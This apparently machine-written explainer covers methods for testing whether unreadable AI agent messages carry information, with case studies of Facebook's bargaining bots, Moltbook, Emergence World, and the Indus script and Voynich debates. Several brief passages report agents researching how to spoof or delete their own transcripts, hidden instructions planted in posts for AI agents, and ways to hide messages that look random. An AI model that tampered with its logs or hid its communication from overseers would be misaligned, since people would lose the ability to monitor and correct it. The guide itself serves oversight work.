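# How to test whether unreadable machine-generated signals carry information

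## What it means for a signal to carry information

AI systems sometimes produce output that people cannot read. Programs that learn a task together may develop their own code. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write garbled working notes while answering a question, and some systems exchange lists of numbers instead of words. Anyone responsible for such a system may need to find out whether this output carries information, what it is about, and whether several systems use it to coordinate.

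Most of the tests come from three research fields. Work on emergent communication studies the signaling conventions that agents (AI systems that take actions, often alongside others) develop on their own while working on a task. Steganalysis detects hidden messages in innocent-looking material, and decipherment recovers meaning from unknown scripts and codes. The following terms apply to all three. A signal, or message, is any output of one system, the sender, that a receiver could take in. The receiver can be another system or the same system later. The sender's state is whatever it observes, knows or is about to do when it produces the signal.

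### Four kinds of output

In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe agents that learned to name pictures with strings of numbers. The agents' "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which 5261 marked food, 2250 baked food and 5211 pizza. A reader would have to compare the strings with the pictures to find this pattern.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself before it answers, so the same model is both sender and receiver. It usually reads as ordinary prose, but it can turn into fragments, stray words from other languages or long repetitions. Such a passage may still be useful to the model, or it may be a useless by-product.

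Vectors are lists of numbers that one neural network passes directly to another. They contain no words to look up and have no obvious units. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a vector channel between two networks amounts to one more internal layer of a single larger network. The investigator therefore partly decides where the sender ends and the receiver begins.

Readable text can also hide a message, a practice known as steganography. Unlike an unreadable signal, such text makes sense to a human reader, who then has no reason to look further.

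In all four cases, the information may be in something other than the symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni cite two experiments in which agents could pass information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what the turns contained, so an investigator who kept only the text of each message would have lost the signal.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is. If a sender uses message m with probability p(m), the entropy of its messages M is

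H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

where the sum runs over all the messages. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. Entropy depends only on how often each message occurs, so it cannot reveal whether the messages are about anything.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the sender's state S and its messages M,

I(S;M) = H(M) − H(M|S)

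where H(M|S) is the uncertainty about the message that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the state.

Suppose a sender has two equally likely states, "red" and "blue", and two signals, A and B. It sends A for red and B for blue 90% of the time and the wrong signal otherwise. A and B are each sent half the time, so the signal's entropy, H(M), is 1 bit. For someone who knows the state, the remaining uncertainty about the signal is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the sender instead chose its signal by flipping a fair coin, the entropy would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero because knowing the state wouldn't help predict the signal.

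| Sender | Entropy of the signals (bits) | Mutual information with the state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the matching signal | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the matching signal 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |
| Sends the wrong signal 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 0 |
| Always sends A | 0 | 0 |

The sender that is usually wrong conveys as much as the one that is usually right, because a receiver can learn to take its signals to mean the opposite. Mutual information measures the link between signals and states, regardless of what an outsider would expect the signals to mean. A sender cannot convey more bits per message than its messages have entropy, but messages with high entropy can still convey nothing, as the coin-flipper shows.

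### Five separate claims

People who report that machines are "communicating" may have any of several claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

- Structure: the messages show a pattern, such as repetition or a fixed order of symbols.
- Dependence: the messages vary with the sender's state. Researchers call this positive signaling.
- Influence: the receiver behaves differently because of the messages, which researchers call positive listening.
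- Reference: the messages stand for something that a person could put into words.
- Coordination: agents fit their actions together by means of the messages.

A signal can have structure without depending on the machine's input. A faulty program that prints A, B, A, B all day produces a perfectly regular sequence, but it would print the same sequence whatever input it received.

A signal can also depend on the state of the world without influencing its receiver. If a thermometer broadcasts accurate readings to a machine whose radio is off, the readings have high mutual information with the temperature but no effect on the machine. Trained agents can also leave a channel unused. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a negotiation experiment in which agents could exchange free messages alongside formal offers. When each agent learned to maximize its own reward, the pair coordinated only through the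 offers. Agents that shared the total reward learned to use the messages.

A signal can influence a receiver without referring to anything. If the coin-flipping sender is paired with a receiver that always turns left on A and right on B, the signal completely determines the receiver's action, but the coin flip that chose the signal doesn't depend on any fact about the world.

Finally, a signal can refer to something without coordinating the agents that use it. Suppose a weather station sends a code for rain and a delivery robot switches to a covered route. The code refers to rain and changes what the robot does, but the station and the robot have no joint plan. If two robots read the same code and both take the covered route, they might look coordinated to an observer, even though each would have gone that way alone.

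The claims also do not always build on one another. Agents can coordinate through signals that refer to nothing outside the arrangement itself, as when a light that turns red or green at random keeps two vehicles from colliding at a crossing. Investigators therefore have to test for coordination directly, since failing to find reference does not rule it out.

### Referential games

Researchers often study these questions with a referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from several candidates. In a version that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the sender sees two photographs, say a dog and a car, drawn from about 500 categories, with one marked as the target. It sends a single symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver sees the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, then points to one of the photographs. Both agents receive a reward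 if it points to the target, but nobody tells them what any symbol should mean.

A receiver without the symbol would be right half the time. The order of the pictures is random and the symbol is the only link to the sender, so if a receiver reliably does better than half, the symbol must depend on which picture is correct and influence the receiver's choice.

A signal can carry information without referring to what an observer would expect. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the photographs and then had them play the same game with blobs of random visual noise. The agents did nearly as well as before, so the symbols were not words for "dog" and "car". Lazaridou and Baroni think the symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual features, and note that a rule comparing the brightness of patches in the two pictures might need as few as two symbols. A person could state such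 a rule, so the symbols may well refer to something. But an investigator who compiled a dictionary from the photographs alone could have written plausible entries that were all wrong.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

The best-known report of a machine "secret language" involved a bargaining game. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of programs at Facebook to divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero unless they reported the same division at the end. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practiced for points against a program of the same kind. When both partners kept learning during practice, their text drifted away from English. The researchers describe this drift in one sentence, then explain that they prevented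 it by stopping one partner from learning and mixing in regular retraining on the human dialogues.

In its blog post about the work, Facebook went further than the paper and said the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". Within a week, Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint from The Atlantic, showed a sample. A program called Bob produced lines such as "i can i i everything else", while its partner Alice produced "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" to the end of the line.

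Later coverage presented the bots' exchanges as purposeful and dangerous. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* described the software as learning a quicker way to communicate. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that nobody had panicked or shut down the project. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those runs and changed the training. Corrections focused on the shutdown claim. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) carries an amendment about why the experiment ended, but still describes a language that both robots understood.

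Nobody offered a test of that description. The sample plainly has structure, but finding out whether Bob's lines depended on Bob's private values would require transcripts of many negotiations. As for whether Bob's lines influenced Alice's, Bob's change a good deal over the exchange, while Alice's six replies differ only in whether the balls "have zero", "0" or "a ball".

The evidence that the signals referred to anything consisted of illustrations. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, suggested that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item, and several outlets repeated this hypothetical. Almost nine years later, Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interpreted one of Bob's lines as a claim to three items with the rest going to Alice, again without citing a test. This guess is reasonable and can be tested.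 If Bob repeats "i" to count, the number of repetitions should correlate with what Bob's side values and ends up with across hundreds of games.

The strongest evidence for coordination was a Facebook spokesperson's remark, reported in Nextgov, that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. But the programs could have reached some deals without using the messages. Two books, one hat and three balls can be divided between two programs in only 24 ways, and programs trained together can settle into a habitual split without communicating. To test whether the messages mattered, we would need to compare how often the programs normally agreed with how often they agreed when their messages were blanked out or swapped with those from another game.

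At the time, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* that the bots' output was probably not like a new kind of human language, "though there's not enough information available to tell". He also compared the transcript to what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense, which suggests that the repeated "to me" came from a network stuck in a loop.

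A private code is still plausible. Working codes have emerged in other experiments that also trained two programs together for reward alone, and Lewis believed the bots had "a simple language" in some sense. The researchers may have been right, but the published material does not establish it.

### The echo on Moltbook

The story returned in early 2026 with Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on January 28. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* described agents proposing an "agent-only language for private communication", and other outlets presented such posts as machines conspiring to escape human control. Kahn compared the episode with 2017 but noted an important difference. Facebook's bots had drifted from English during training, while the agents on Moltbook ran on finished models that were no longer learning. The agents wrote about wanting a secret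 channel, a theme common in the science fiction and forum posts on which such models train, but they wrote in fluent English, so there was no unreadable signal to examine.

It was also unclear who the senders were. Kahn reports that a researcher traced two of the most viral screenshots about private communication to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that a third showed a post that did not exist. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the regularity of posting times to separate agents running on a schedule from agents that people were prompting by hand. Claims about secret languages made up 0.75% of content before a 44-hour shutdown of the site and 0.48% after it, but the change was too small for Li to attribute the claims to either group. These figures count posts that mention secret languages, so they don't show whether any existed.

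Other researchers did measure the effects of the agents' ordinary, readable messages. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in the first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of viral templates. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the posts an agent wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. The later posts moved no closer in content to the post the agent had commented on than to a random post from the same day. This is evidence against a lasting influence on what agents post about, but it doesn't show whether their immediate replies, or their actions elsewhere, depended on what they had read.

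Some Moltbook posts contained text meant to change what its receivers did. Kahn cites an analysis that found hidden instructions to AI agents in 2.6% of posts. These instructions could lead an agent to compromise its user's privacy or security. The 2.6% figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed them.

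## Collecting the messages and ruling out ordinary explanations

The published sample of Bob and Alice's negotiation is too short for any test beyond spotting repetition. Investigators can avoid this problem by deciding what to save before the agents start work. They can then check whether unreadable text has an ordinary cause, such as shorthand or a software fault, before looking for a private code.

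### What to record

A platform can save a detailed record of what its agents do. Emergence World, a simulated town where AI agents live for weeks at a time, logs every action, line of dialogue, memory entry, vote, proposal and tool call with its full context (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). A tool call is an agent's request to run a program, for example to search the web. An investigator with a less complete record cannot run some tests.

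| Missing item | What the investigator can no longer test |
|---|---|
| Exact characters of each message | Whether software garbled the text, or whether readable text hides a message |
| Order and timing | Whether a message came before the action it seems to have caused, or whether the timing is itself a signal |
| Sender and receiver identities | Which agents share a code, or whether a message affected the agent that received it |
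| What the sender could see | Whether messages depend on the sender's state, and what they refer to |
| What the receiver could see | Whether the receiver relied on the message or learned the same thing another way |
| Each agent's later actions | Whether messages influence receivers or help agents coordinate |
| Model version and sampling settings (which control how a model picks its next word) | Whether a faulty server produced the text, or what changes when the agents run again without the messages |

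Investigators can easily underestimate how much each agent could see. In Emergence World, agents can speak to someone nearby, send a message over a distance or post on a public billboard, so a line of text may reach one agent or the whole town. Each agent also has a searchable memory of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. It may act on a message days after receiving it, or on its own diary entry. The town also receives New York's real weather and live news. If two agents start using the same odd word, both may have taken it from one news story, and investigators can only find this out if they have a record of what each agent read.

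Researchers can also use timing and exposure to distinguish a word that spread from one that several agents coined independently. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from simulated towns, simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Adoption rose with exposure and peaked near the agent that coined the name, a pattern that nobody could find without knowing when each message was sent and to whom.

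When agents belong to different people, the investigator also needs to know who operates each one and what instructions they gave it. Otherwise, the investigator may mistake a person's request for an agent's invention. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) measured the novelty of 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents on Moltbook, then drew on interviews with 11 owners and surveys of 53. The agents that wrote least like people tended to have owners who treated the site as a new world to explore. The researchers found this association among agents they had selected for novelty, so it doesn't show that the owners caused the unusual writing.

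The platform should record the log, and agents should have no way to change it. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts.

### Ordinary explanations for unreadable text

An ordinary explanation for why people cannot read a message may not settle whether the message carries information. An abbreviation can convey as much as the phrase it replaces, while a faulty server may produce pure noise. The aim at this stage is to recover readable text where possible and identify which messages came from a fault. Most of the checks require only the log.

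Encoding faults are the easiest to check. Computers store text as numbers called bytes and need a rule for turning them into characters. If a program reads text with a different rule from the one used to write it, the Russian word "да" ("yes") can appear as "Ð´Ð°". The investigator can decode the original bytes under each of the common rules. If one of them produces a long passage of fluent text, the result is very unlikely to be chance. Some strings have also been deliberately converted for routine reasons. Base64, a standard way of sending files as text, turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=", and any programming language can reverse it. If the log contains only what appeared on a screen, with a placeholder wherever a character failed to display, the original may be lost. The investigator should keep the garbled version even after a successful repair, because it may be the version the receiver processed.

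Text in an unfamiliar alphabet may be in a human language that nobody on the team reads. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that text that seems novel is often written in a rare human script. Chatbots can drift into such scripts without being told to. Nautilus describes conversations between AI models that had mostly turned to themes of cosmic unity by turn 30, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of empty space. Looking up a character's number in Unicode, the international standard for characters, identifies its script in seconds. Identifying the language takes longer, because a model can write English words in Greek letters or scatter foreign characters as decoration. Translation software can produce plausible phrases from nonsense, so two people who know the language should translate the passage separately and compare results.

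A passage may also switch between languages partway through. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the output of DeepSeek-R1-Zero suffered from "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing". This model learned to reason by trial and error, without a stage of training on how people converse. Translating every fragment into one language tests for this. If the result forms a continuous argument, language mixing explains why the passage looked strange. A flaw in the training data, such as translated questions paired with untranslated answers, can also make a model reply in the wrong language.

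A language model that has written a phrase several times often becomes more likely to write it again, so it can get stuck in a loop. Software can find these loops by searching for phrases that repeat back to back, and the investigator can then check where each one ends. If every loop runs until it hits the system's length limit, the limit determined the number of repetitions, not the sender. If loops stop at different points, the count could mean something, as in the suggestion that Bob repeated "i" to count items. Those messages should stay in the sample for later tests.

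Abbreviations are harder to recognize because they arise gradually. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a second Emergence World experiment in which one agent would introduce an expression, others would take it up, and soon they no longer explained it. Any explanation is therefore likely to be near the first use. The investigator should find that first use, work out a longer form, and substitute it in later messages to see whether they make sense. If the log starts halfway through, the explanation may be missing, and ordinary shorthand can look like a code. The investigator can also mistake a code for shorthand, because a determined reader can make almost any expansion fit a handful of messages. The expansion should therefore be tested on messages that the investigator did not use to guess the meaning.

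Technical jargon may be defined outside the conversation, so the investigator should search specialist dictionaries, the agents' instructions, the documents they read and the names of their tools. Agents can also add to this vocabulary by naming tools they build. In the simulated towns that Baronchelli studied, agents built 50 tools that towns then voted to register, and 29 of these were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. A strange word in a message may be the name of such a tool, and the tool's code will then show what it does. A dictionary match is weaker evidence, because agents can use a standard term in a sense of their own.

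Checking for faults in the software and machines that run a model requires access to the model. The server may have a damaged copy of the model, or mark the start and end of each message incorrectly. The sampling settings may also be wrong. One of these, temperature, controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If a sensible word is r times as likely as a particular stray word at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 therefore falls to about 32 to 1 at temperature 2. Because there are tens of thousands of possible stray words, the text can quickly become a jumble.

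To test for such a fault, the investigator sends the saved input several times to a separate installation, known to work, of the same model version, using the intended settings. If the strange text appears only on the original server, a serving fault is the likely cause. If it appears on both, the cause is more likely to be the model or its input. Language models tend to continue in the style of what they have just read, so an agent may keep producing garbled text after engineers repair the server. Running the input again without the garbled history will show whether this is happening. If every agent's text deteriorates at the moment of a software update, the server is probably at fault, because a convention would more likely start with one agent and spread to those that read its messages.

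### Emergence World 2

The second Emergence World experiment produced the most widely reported case of unreadable agent messages in 2026. Emergence, a New York company, placed ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven of the worlds each used a single company's model, and the eighth used a mixture. Nobody told the agents to invent a language.

In *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, Fernández de Lis (2026) reports the share of messages that the researchers could not understand. Within days, it approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and passed 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world, but stayed below 5% almost the whole time in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

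These percentages depend on how human readers judged the messages. Someone who sees a single message may mark "clean null" as opaque, while someone who has read the previous week's conversation may find it clear. To interpret the figures, an investigator would need to ask Emergence how many people rated each message, how often they agreed, how much of the conversation they saw, and how they rated messages that were only partly clear. The raters should also have judged messages without knowing which model wrote them. Outsiders could not repeat the ratings at first because they lacked the full transcripts. As of September 23, Emergence had published the agents' profiles, tool list and settings but not the transcripts, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

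Some of the opaque terms turned out to have recoverable meanings. Fernández de Lis gives three examples.

| Term | World | Recovered meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean null | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's own name to it | 1,065 |
| cold read | Mixed | An independent check used to settle a dispute | 1,472 |

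All three look like shorthand or adapted jargon. Scientists already call a finding of no effect a "null result", for example. Longer sentences can be explained the same way. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) takes "cold hands" to mean independent reviewers, so the sentence describes a paper that improved with each of three reviews.

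This works less well on other sentences. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is an established term for a charge on holding an asset, and the agents used it to mean a tax on idle wealth. SmarterArticles argues that the sentence is compression, not a cipher, because its parts can be recovered. But understanding the parts does not explain the whole sentence, and Tech Times UK still found the rest of it hard to interpret.

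Even a successful gloss may be slightly wrong. According to Baronchelli, when agents in one town called something a "clean null", they meant that a proper test of a claim had found no effect. This is close to the table's meaning but not identical. If an agent asks a colleague a question and confirms that no reply came, the silence could be a clean null in the table's sense but not in the sense Baronchelli reports, because nobody tested a claim. The difference mattered in practice when an agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool, since anyone reading the results would need to know what counted as a proper test.

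Baronchelli points out that the experiment showed neither deliberate hiding nor an entirely new language, although Fernández de Lis's headline suggests that the agents meant to exclude people. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon with no clear referent. The jargon most needs further testing, since it could contain either private meanings or empty phrases that agents copied from one another.

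An opacity percentage cannot distinguish efficient shorthand from nonsense, because a collection of either could score 55%. It measures how hard the messages are to read, not whether they depended on what the sender knew, changed what the receiver did, referred to anything or helped the agents coordinate. Scores for the legibility of a model's private reasoning have the same limit.

A low percentage doesn't guarantee that outsiders understand the agents either. In a separate experiment that Baronchelli describes, groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen, the model whose world had stayed so readable, gave the objects names such as "red" and "green" despite having no information about color. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, the researchers compared the agents' names for each object over the last 20 rounds. Pairs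 of agents from the same group chose matching names 63% of the time, compared with 16% for pairs from different groups, even after the researchers matched up the groups' objects to make agreement as high as possible. A rater would have found every word legible without knowing which object "red" meant in a given group.

The differences between the models are also uncertain, because Emergence ran each world only once. The ten agents in a world read and copied one another, so a single catchphrase could raise the opacity of thousands of messages. Several runs of each model would show whether Gemini agents reliably become harder to follow than Qwen agents. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform built to study how agents' communication evolves. Researchers can run new experiments on platforms like it.

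## What the statistics of the messages alone can show

Sometimes an investigator has only the messages, for example because the log omits what the agents saw and did, or because the investigator is an outsider with only a transcript. The investigator can still count symbols, measure how predictable their order is and compare the results with other texts. Of the five claims about machine communication, these methods directly test only the claim that the messages have structure. Researchers have often tried to draw further conclusions from them, most famously in disputes over the Indus script and the Voynich manuscript.

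### What an investigator can count

Before counting anything, the investigator has to decide what makes up one symbol, such as a character, a word or a token (the chunk of text that a language model handles as a unit). A poor choice can hide all the structure. In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems*, the computational linguist Sproat gives the example of DNA, which looks almost random when measured one base at a time, although its information lies in sequences thousands of bases long. Each measurement is therefore worth repeating with units of several sizes.

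The simplest statistic is how often each symbol occurs. In most human texts, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r^α. Here r is the word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, and α is close to 1. The second most common word then occurs about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often.

Conditional entropy takes order into account. It measures how unpredictable the next symbol, y, is for someone who knows the current one, x:

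H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose an agent's output has A in every other place, with B or C equally likely in between, as in A B A C A C A B. Half the symbols are A and a quarter each are B and C, so the entropy of single symbols is 1.5 bits. After A, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about what comes next. After B or C, the next symbol is always A, so there is none. The conditional entropy is the average, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits. It would be the same whether the agent chose between B and C by checking the weather or by tossing a coin.

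Small samples distort estimates of conditional entropy. A system with 417 symbols has about 174,000 possible pairs, and most will never occur in a text of 7,000 symbols. Treating the missing pairs as impossible makes the text look more orderly than it is. Smoothing, which gives unseen pairs a small probability, can have the opposite effect. When Sproat used smaller samples of the same Arabic headlines, the estimate rose.

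A good remedy is to compare the text with shuffled copies of itself, which have the same symbols in a random order. Long shuffled copies of the A, B, C text would have a conditional entropy close to 1.5 bits. If the original text's conditional entropy is lower than that of each of 1,000 shuffled copies, the order of its symbols is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Compression programs such as gzip can find longer patterns because they shorten a file by replacing each repeated stretch with a reference to an earlier occurrence. The investigator joins the messages into one file, divides its compressed size by its original size, and does the same for shuffled copies. If the real file shrinks more, it contains repeated sequences that symbol frequencies alone do not explain.

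Other statistics describe the order of symbols in more detail. Block entropy is the entropy of runs of two, three or more symbols. It grows slowly with run length if symbols constrain their neighbors. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two symbols occur together with how often they would by chance. A pair that is eight times as common as expected scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An investigator can also list the symbols that tend to open or close a message.

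### Random text with structure, and messages that look random

Random typing can produce a curve close to Zipf's law, as the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957. If a monkey hits 26 letters and a space bar with equal probability, each word is 27 times rarer than a word one letter shorter, but there are 26 times as many possible words of its length. Frequency therefore falls by a factor of 27 each time rank grows by a factor of about 26, so α = log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01. The curve has steps because all words of the same length are equally likely, but unequal letter frequencies smooth them out.

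A signal can carry information even when its statistics show no structure. Suppose a sender and receiver share a secret list of coin tosses. For each bit of the message, the sender transmits the bit unchanged if the next toss is heads and reverses it if the toss is tails. To anyone without the list, the transmission looks like a series of coin tosses, and no statistic will reveal a pattern in it, but the receiver can use the list to recover every bit. Practical encryption usually replaces the long list with a short key and a formula, but the output still looks random in ordinary tests.

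Good compression produces random-looking output because it removes whatever was predictable, which is why compressing a file a second time saves almost no space. Near-maximum entropy is therefore equally consistent with noise, encryption and very efficient coding.

### The Indus script

The Indus civilization flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. It left thousands of short inscriptions on seals, tablets and pots, which most scholars have assumed to be writing. Parpola's *Is the Indus script indeed not a writing system?* defends the traditional view that the signs stand for words and syllables, as in Sumerian.

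Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004), in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis*, argued that Indus signs did not record speech. The inscriptions average 4.6 signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Farmer and colleagues rejected other scholars' suggestion that longer texts on bark or cloth had rotted away, because other ancient societies that wrote on perishable materials also left long texts on durable ones. In *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel*, they said that one inscription of at least 50 signs, distributed as in a true script, would refute their theory and win the prize.

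They also pointed to a lack of repetition. A script that spells out sounds has to reuse its common signs, as English reuses the letter "e". But of the 20 most common Indus signs, five never appear twice in the same inscription, and another five repeat within only one inscription each, out of 2,905. Overall sign frequencies did not help either side, because the curves for Indus signs, Egyptian hieroglyphs and Scottish coats of arms nearly overlap.

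*Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (Rao, Yadav and colleagues, 2009) introduced conditional entropy into the debate. Rao and colleagues compared 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing about 7,000 signs, with samples of English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil and Sumerian. They also generated two artificial systems, one in which every sign was equally likely to follow any other and one in which each sign had only one possible successor. The conditional entropy of the Indus signs fell between these extremes, among the languages and closest to Sumerian and Old Tamil. DNA and protein sequences had higher conditional entropy, and a Fortran program had lower. Rao and colleagues concluded that the result made it more probable that the signs represented language.

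In *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (2010), Sproat objected that the artificial systems were poor stand-ins for real ones. A completely rigid system would convey nothing, because each sign would determine the next. A system in which all signs are equally common is also unlikely, because the things that symbols represent are not equally common. Sproat then generated symbols at random from a Zipf-like distribution. The resulting curve closely matched the Indus one, even though each symbol was chosen without regard to the one before.

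Rao, Yadav and colleagues replied in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* (2010) that they had never offered entropy as proof. They compared it to glimpsing stripes in a jungle, which makes a tiger more likely even though the animal might be a zebra. They argued that the Indus signs also run in lines, have a usual direction, combine with one another and appear on many kinds of object, and that few non-linguistic systems would share all these features. They also calculated block entropies for runs of up to six signs, and the Indus texts again fell among the languages. They argued that Sproat's random sequences would not match these block entropies.

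The main counterexample in Sproat's *Reply to Rao et al. and Lee et al* was a set of symbols for gods carved on Mesopotamian boundary stones. Scholars know what the symbols stand for, and they are not writing. But they are often arranged in lines, with the more important gods tending to come first. Some of the symbols are joined together, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law.

Sproat also explained that evidence favors a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose 95% of writing systems fall in the middle range of conditional entropy, but so do 90% of other symbol systems. Finding an unknown system in that range multiplies the odds that it is writing by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Rao's team had not measured enough real non-linguistic systems to estimate how many of them fall in that range.

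In 2014, Sproat tried to fill this gap by comparing 14 writing systems with seven other symbol systems, including totem poles, weather-forecast icons and the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns. Conditional entropy did not separate the two groups. The symbols for gods, which Rao's team had expected to be rigidly ordered, had the highest conditional entropy, and Chinese had the lowest. Block entropies overlapped too. A randomly generated corpus with the Indus sign frequencies had the highest block entropy, but it was not far above that of some real languages.

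A measure of repetition did better. Sproat counted each time a symbol reappeared in a text, then calculated the share of these repeats that immediately followed the same symbol. In A A B A C D B, there are three repeats (two As and one B), and one of them is adjacent, so the score is 0.33. Most writing systems scored below 0.1.

| Corpus | Writing? | Share of repeats that are adjacent |
|---|---|---|
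| Barn stars | No | 0.86 |
| Weather icons | No | 0.79 |
| Sumerian | Yes | 0.67 |
| Indus seals | Disputed | 0.58 |
| Egyptian | Yes | 0.10 |
| Symbols for gods | No | 0.099 |
| Chinese | Yes | 0.048 |
| English | Yes | 0.035 |

Sproat then trained 100 simple classifiers on several measures at once, and 98 of them labeled the Indus seals non-linguistic. Text length weakens this evidence, because repeats in a short text are more likely to be adjacent, so the repetition score partly reflects length. Sumerian is certainly writing, but Sproat's corpus divided it into short pieces, and 92 of the 100 classifiers mislabeled it. When Sproat calculated repetition from texts cut to six symbols, 85 classifiers still called the Indus seals non-linguistic, but they averaged only 63% accuracy on systems of known status, less than the 66% they would have scored by always guessing "writing". Sproat defends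 length as relevant evidence in itself, since a true script should allow long texts, but the shortness of the Indus texts is the observation that Farmer and colleagues began with.

A similar dispute concerned the symbols the Picts carved on stones in early medieval Scotland. Rob Lee and two colleagues devised a classifier that identified them as writing. On Sproat's corpora, it also classified barn stars, which are purely decorative, as letters. In *A Response to Richard Sproat on Random Systems, Writing, and Entropy*, Lee, Jonathan and Ziman answered an earlier version of the criticism by adding a shuffling test. In 80% of their samples of real scripts, and in the Pictish symbols, conditional entropy was lower than in every shuffled copy. Sproat accepted that the test could detect random sequences, but noted that the symbols for gods would also pass, because their order isn't random even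 though they aren't writing.

The two teams later replied together in *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2015). They accused Sproat of misunderstanding their approach and selecting results, and maintained that the new entropy figures favored the view that the Indus signs were writing. Those figures place the Indus signs within the range of languages, but they place other systems there too, so Sproat's argument about entropy is stronger. The claim that the signs were not writing is still unproven.

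A reading that other scholars could check would settle the matter, but they have accepted none so far. BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians* reports that Rao receives emails every week from people who believe they have deciphered the script. On December 4, National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) covered a preprint with the latest claim, which is also disputed.

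The debate is about whether signals are language, which is a narrower question than whether they carry information. Weather icons are not language, and their repetition score is among the highest in the table, but they carry information about whether to expect rain. An agent's messages could fail every test for resemblance to language and still depend closely on the information the agent has.

### The Voynich manuscript

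The Voynich manuscript is an illustrated book from the early 15th century, written in an unknown script. Many people have announced translations, but none is generally accepted. Unlike the Indus inscriptions, it is long, with more than 30,000 words, so researchers can study how its vocabulary changes from page to page.

Montemurro and Zanette (2013), in *Keywords and Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript*, looked for words that cluster in particular parts of the manuscript. In an ordinary book, "the" is spread fairly evenly, while a word tied to a topic is concentrated in a few chapters. They compared each word's distribution with its distribution in a shuffled text. Many Voynich words were strongly clustered, and sections with similar illustrations, such as those of plants, tended to share vocabulary. They took this as evidence of a real message, arguing that a medieval hoaxer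 would have had no reason to imitate such patterns.

But a hoaxer could have produced clusters without intending to. In *A Possible Generating Algorithm of the Voynich Manuscript*, Timm and Schinner (2020) proposed that the scribe made up text by copying words from nearby lines and altering them slightly. Similar words then collect on the same pages, and the vocabulary gradually changes as the copying continues. A computer program using this method produced meaningless text with many of the manuscript's statistical properties, including a Zipf-like distribution of words.

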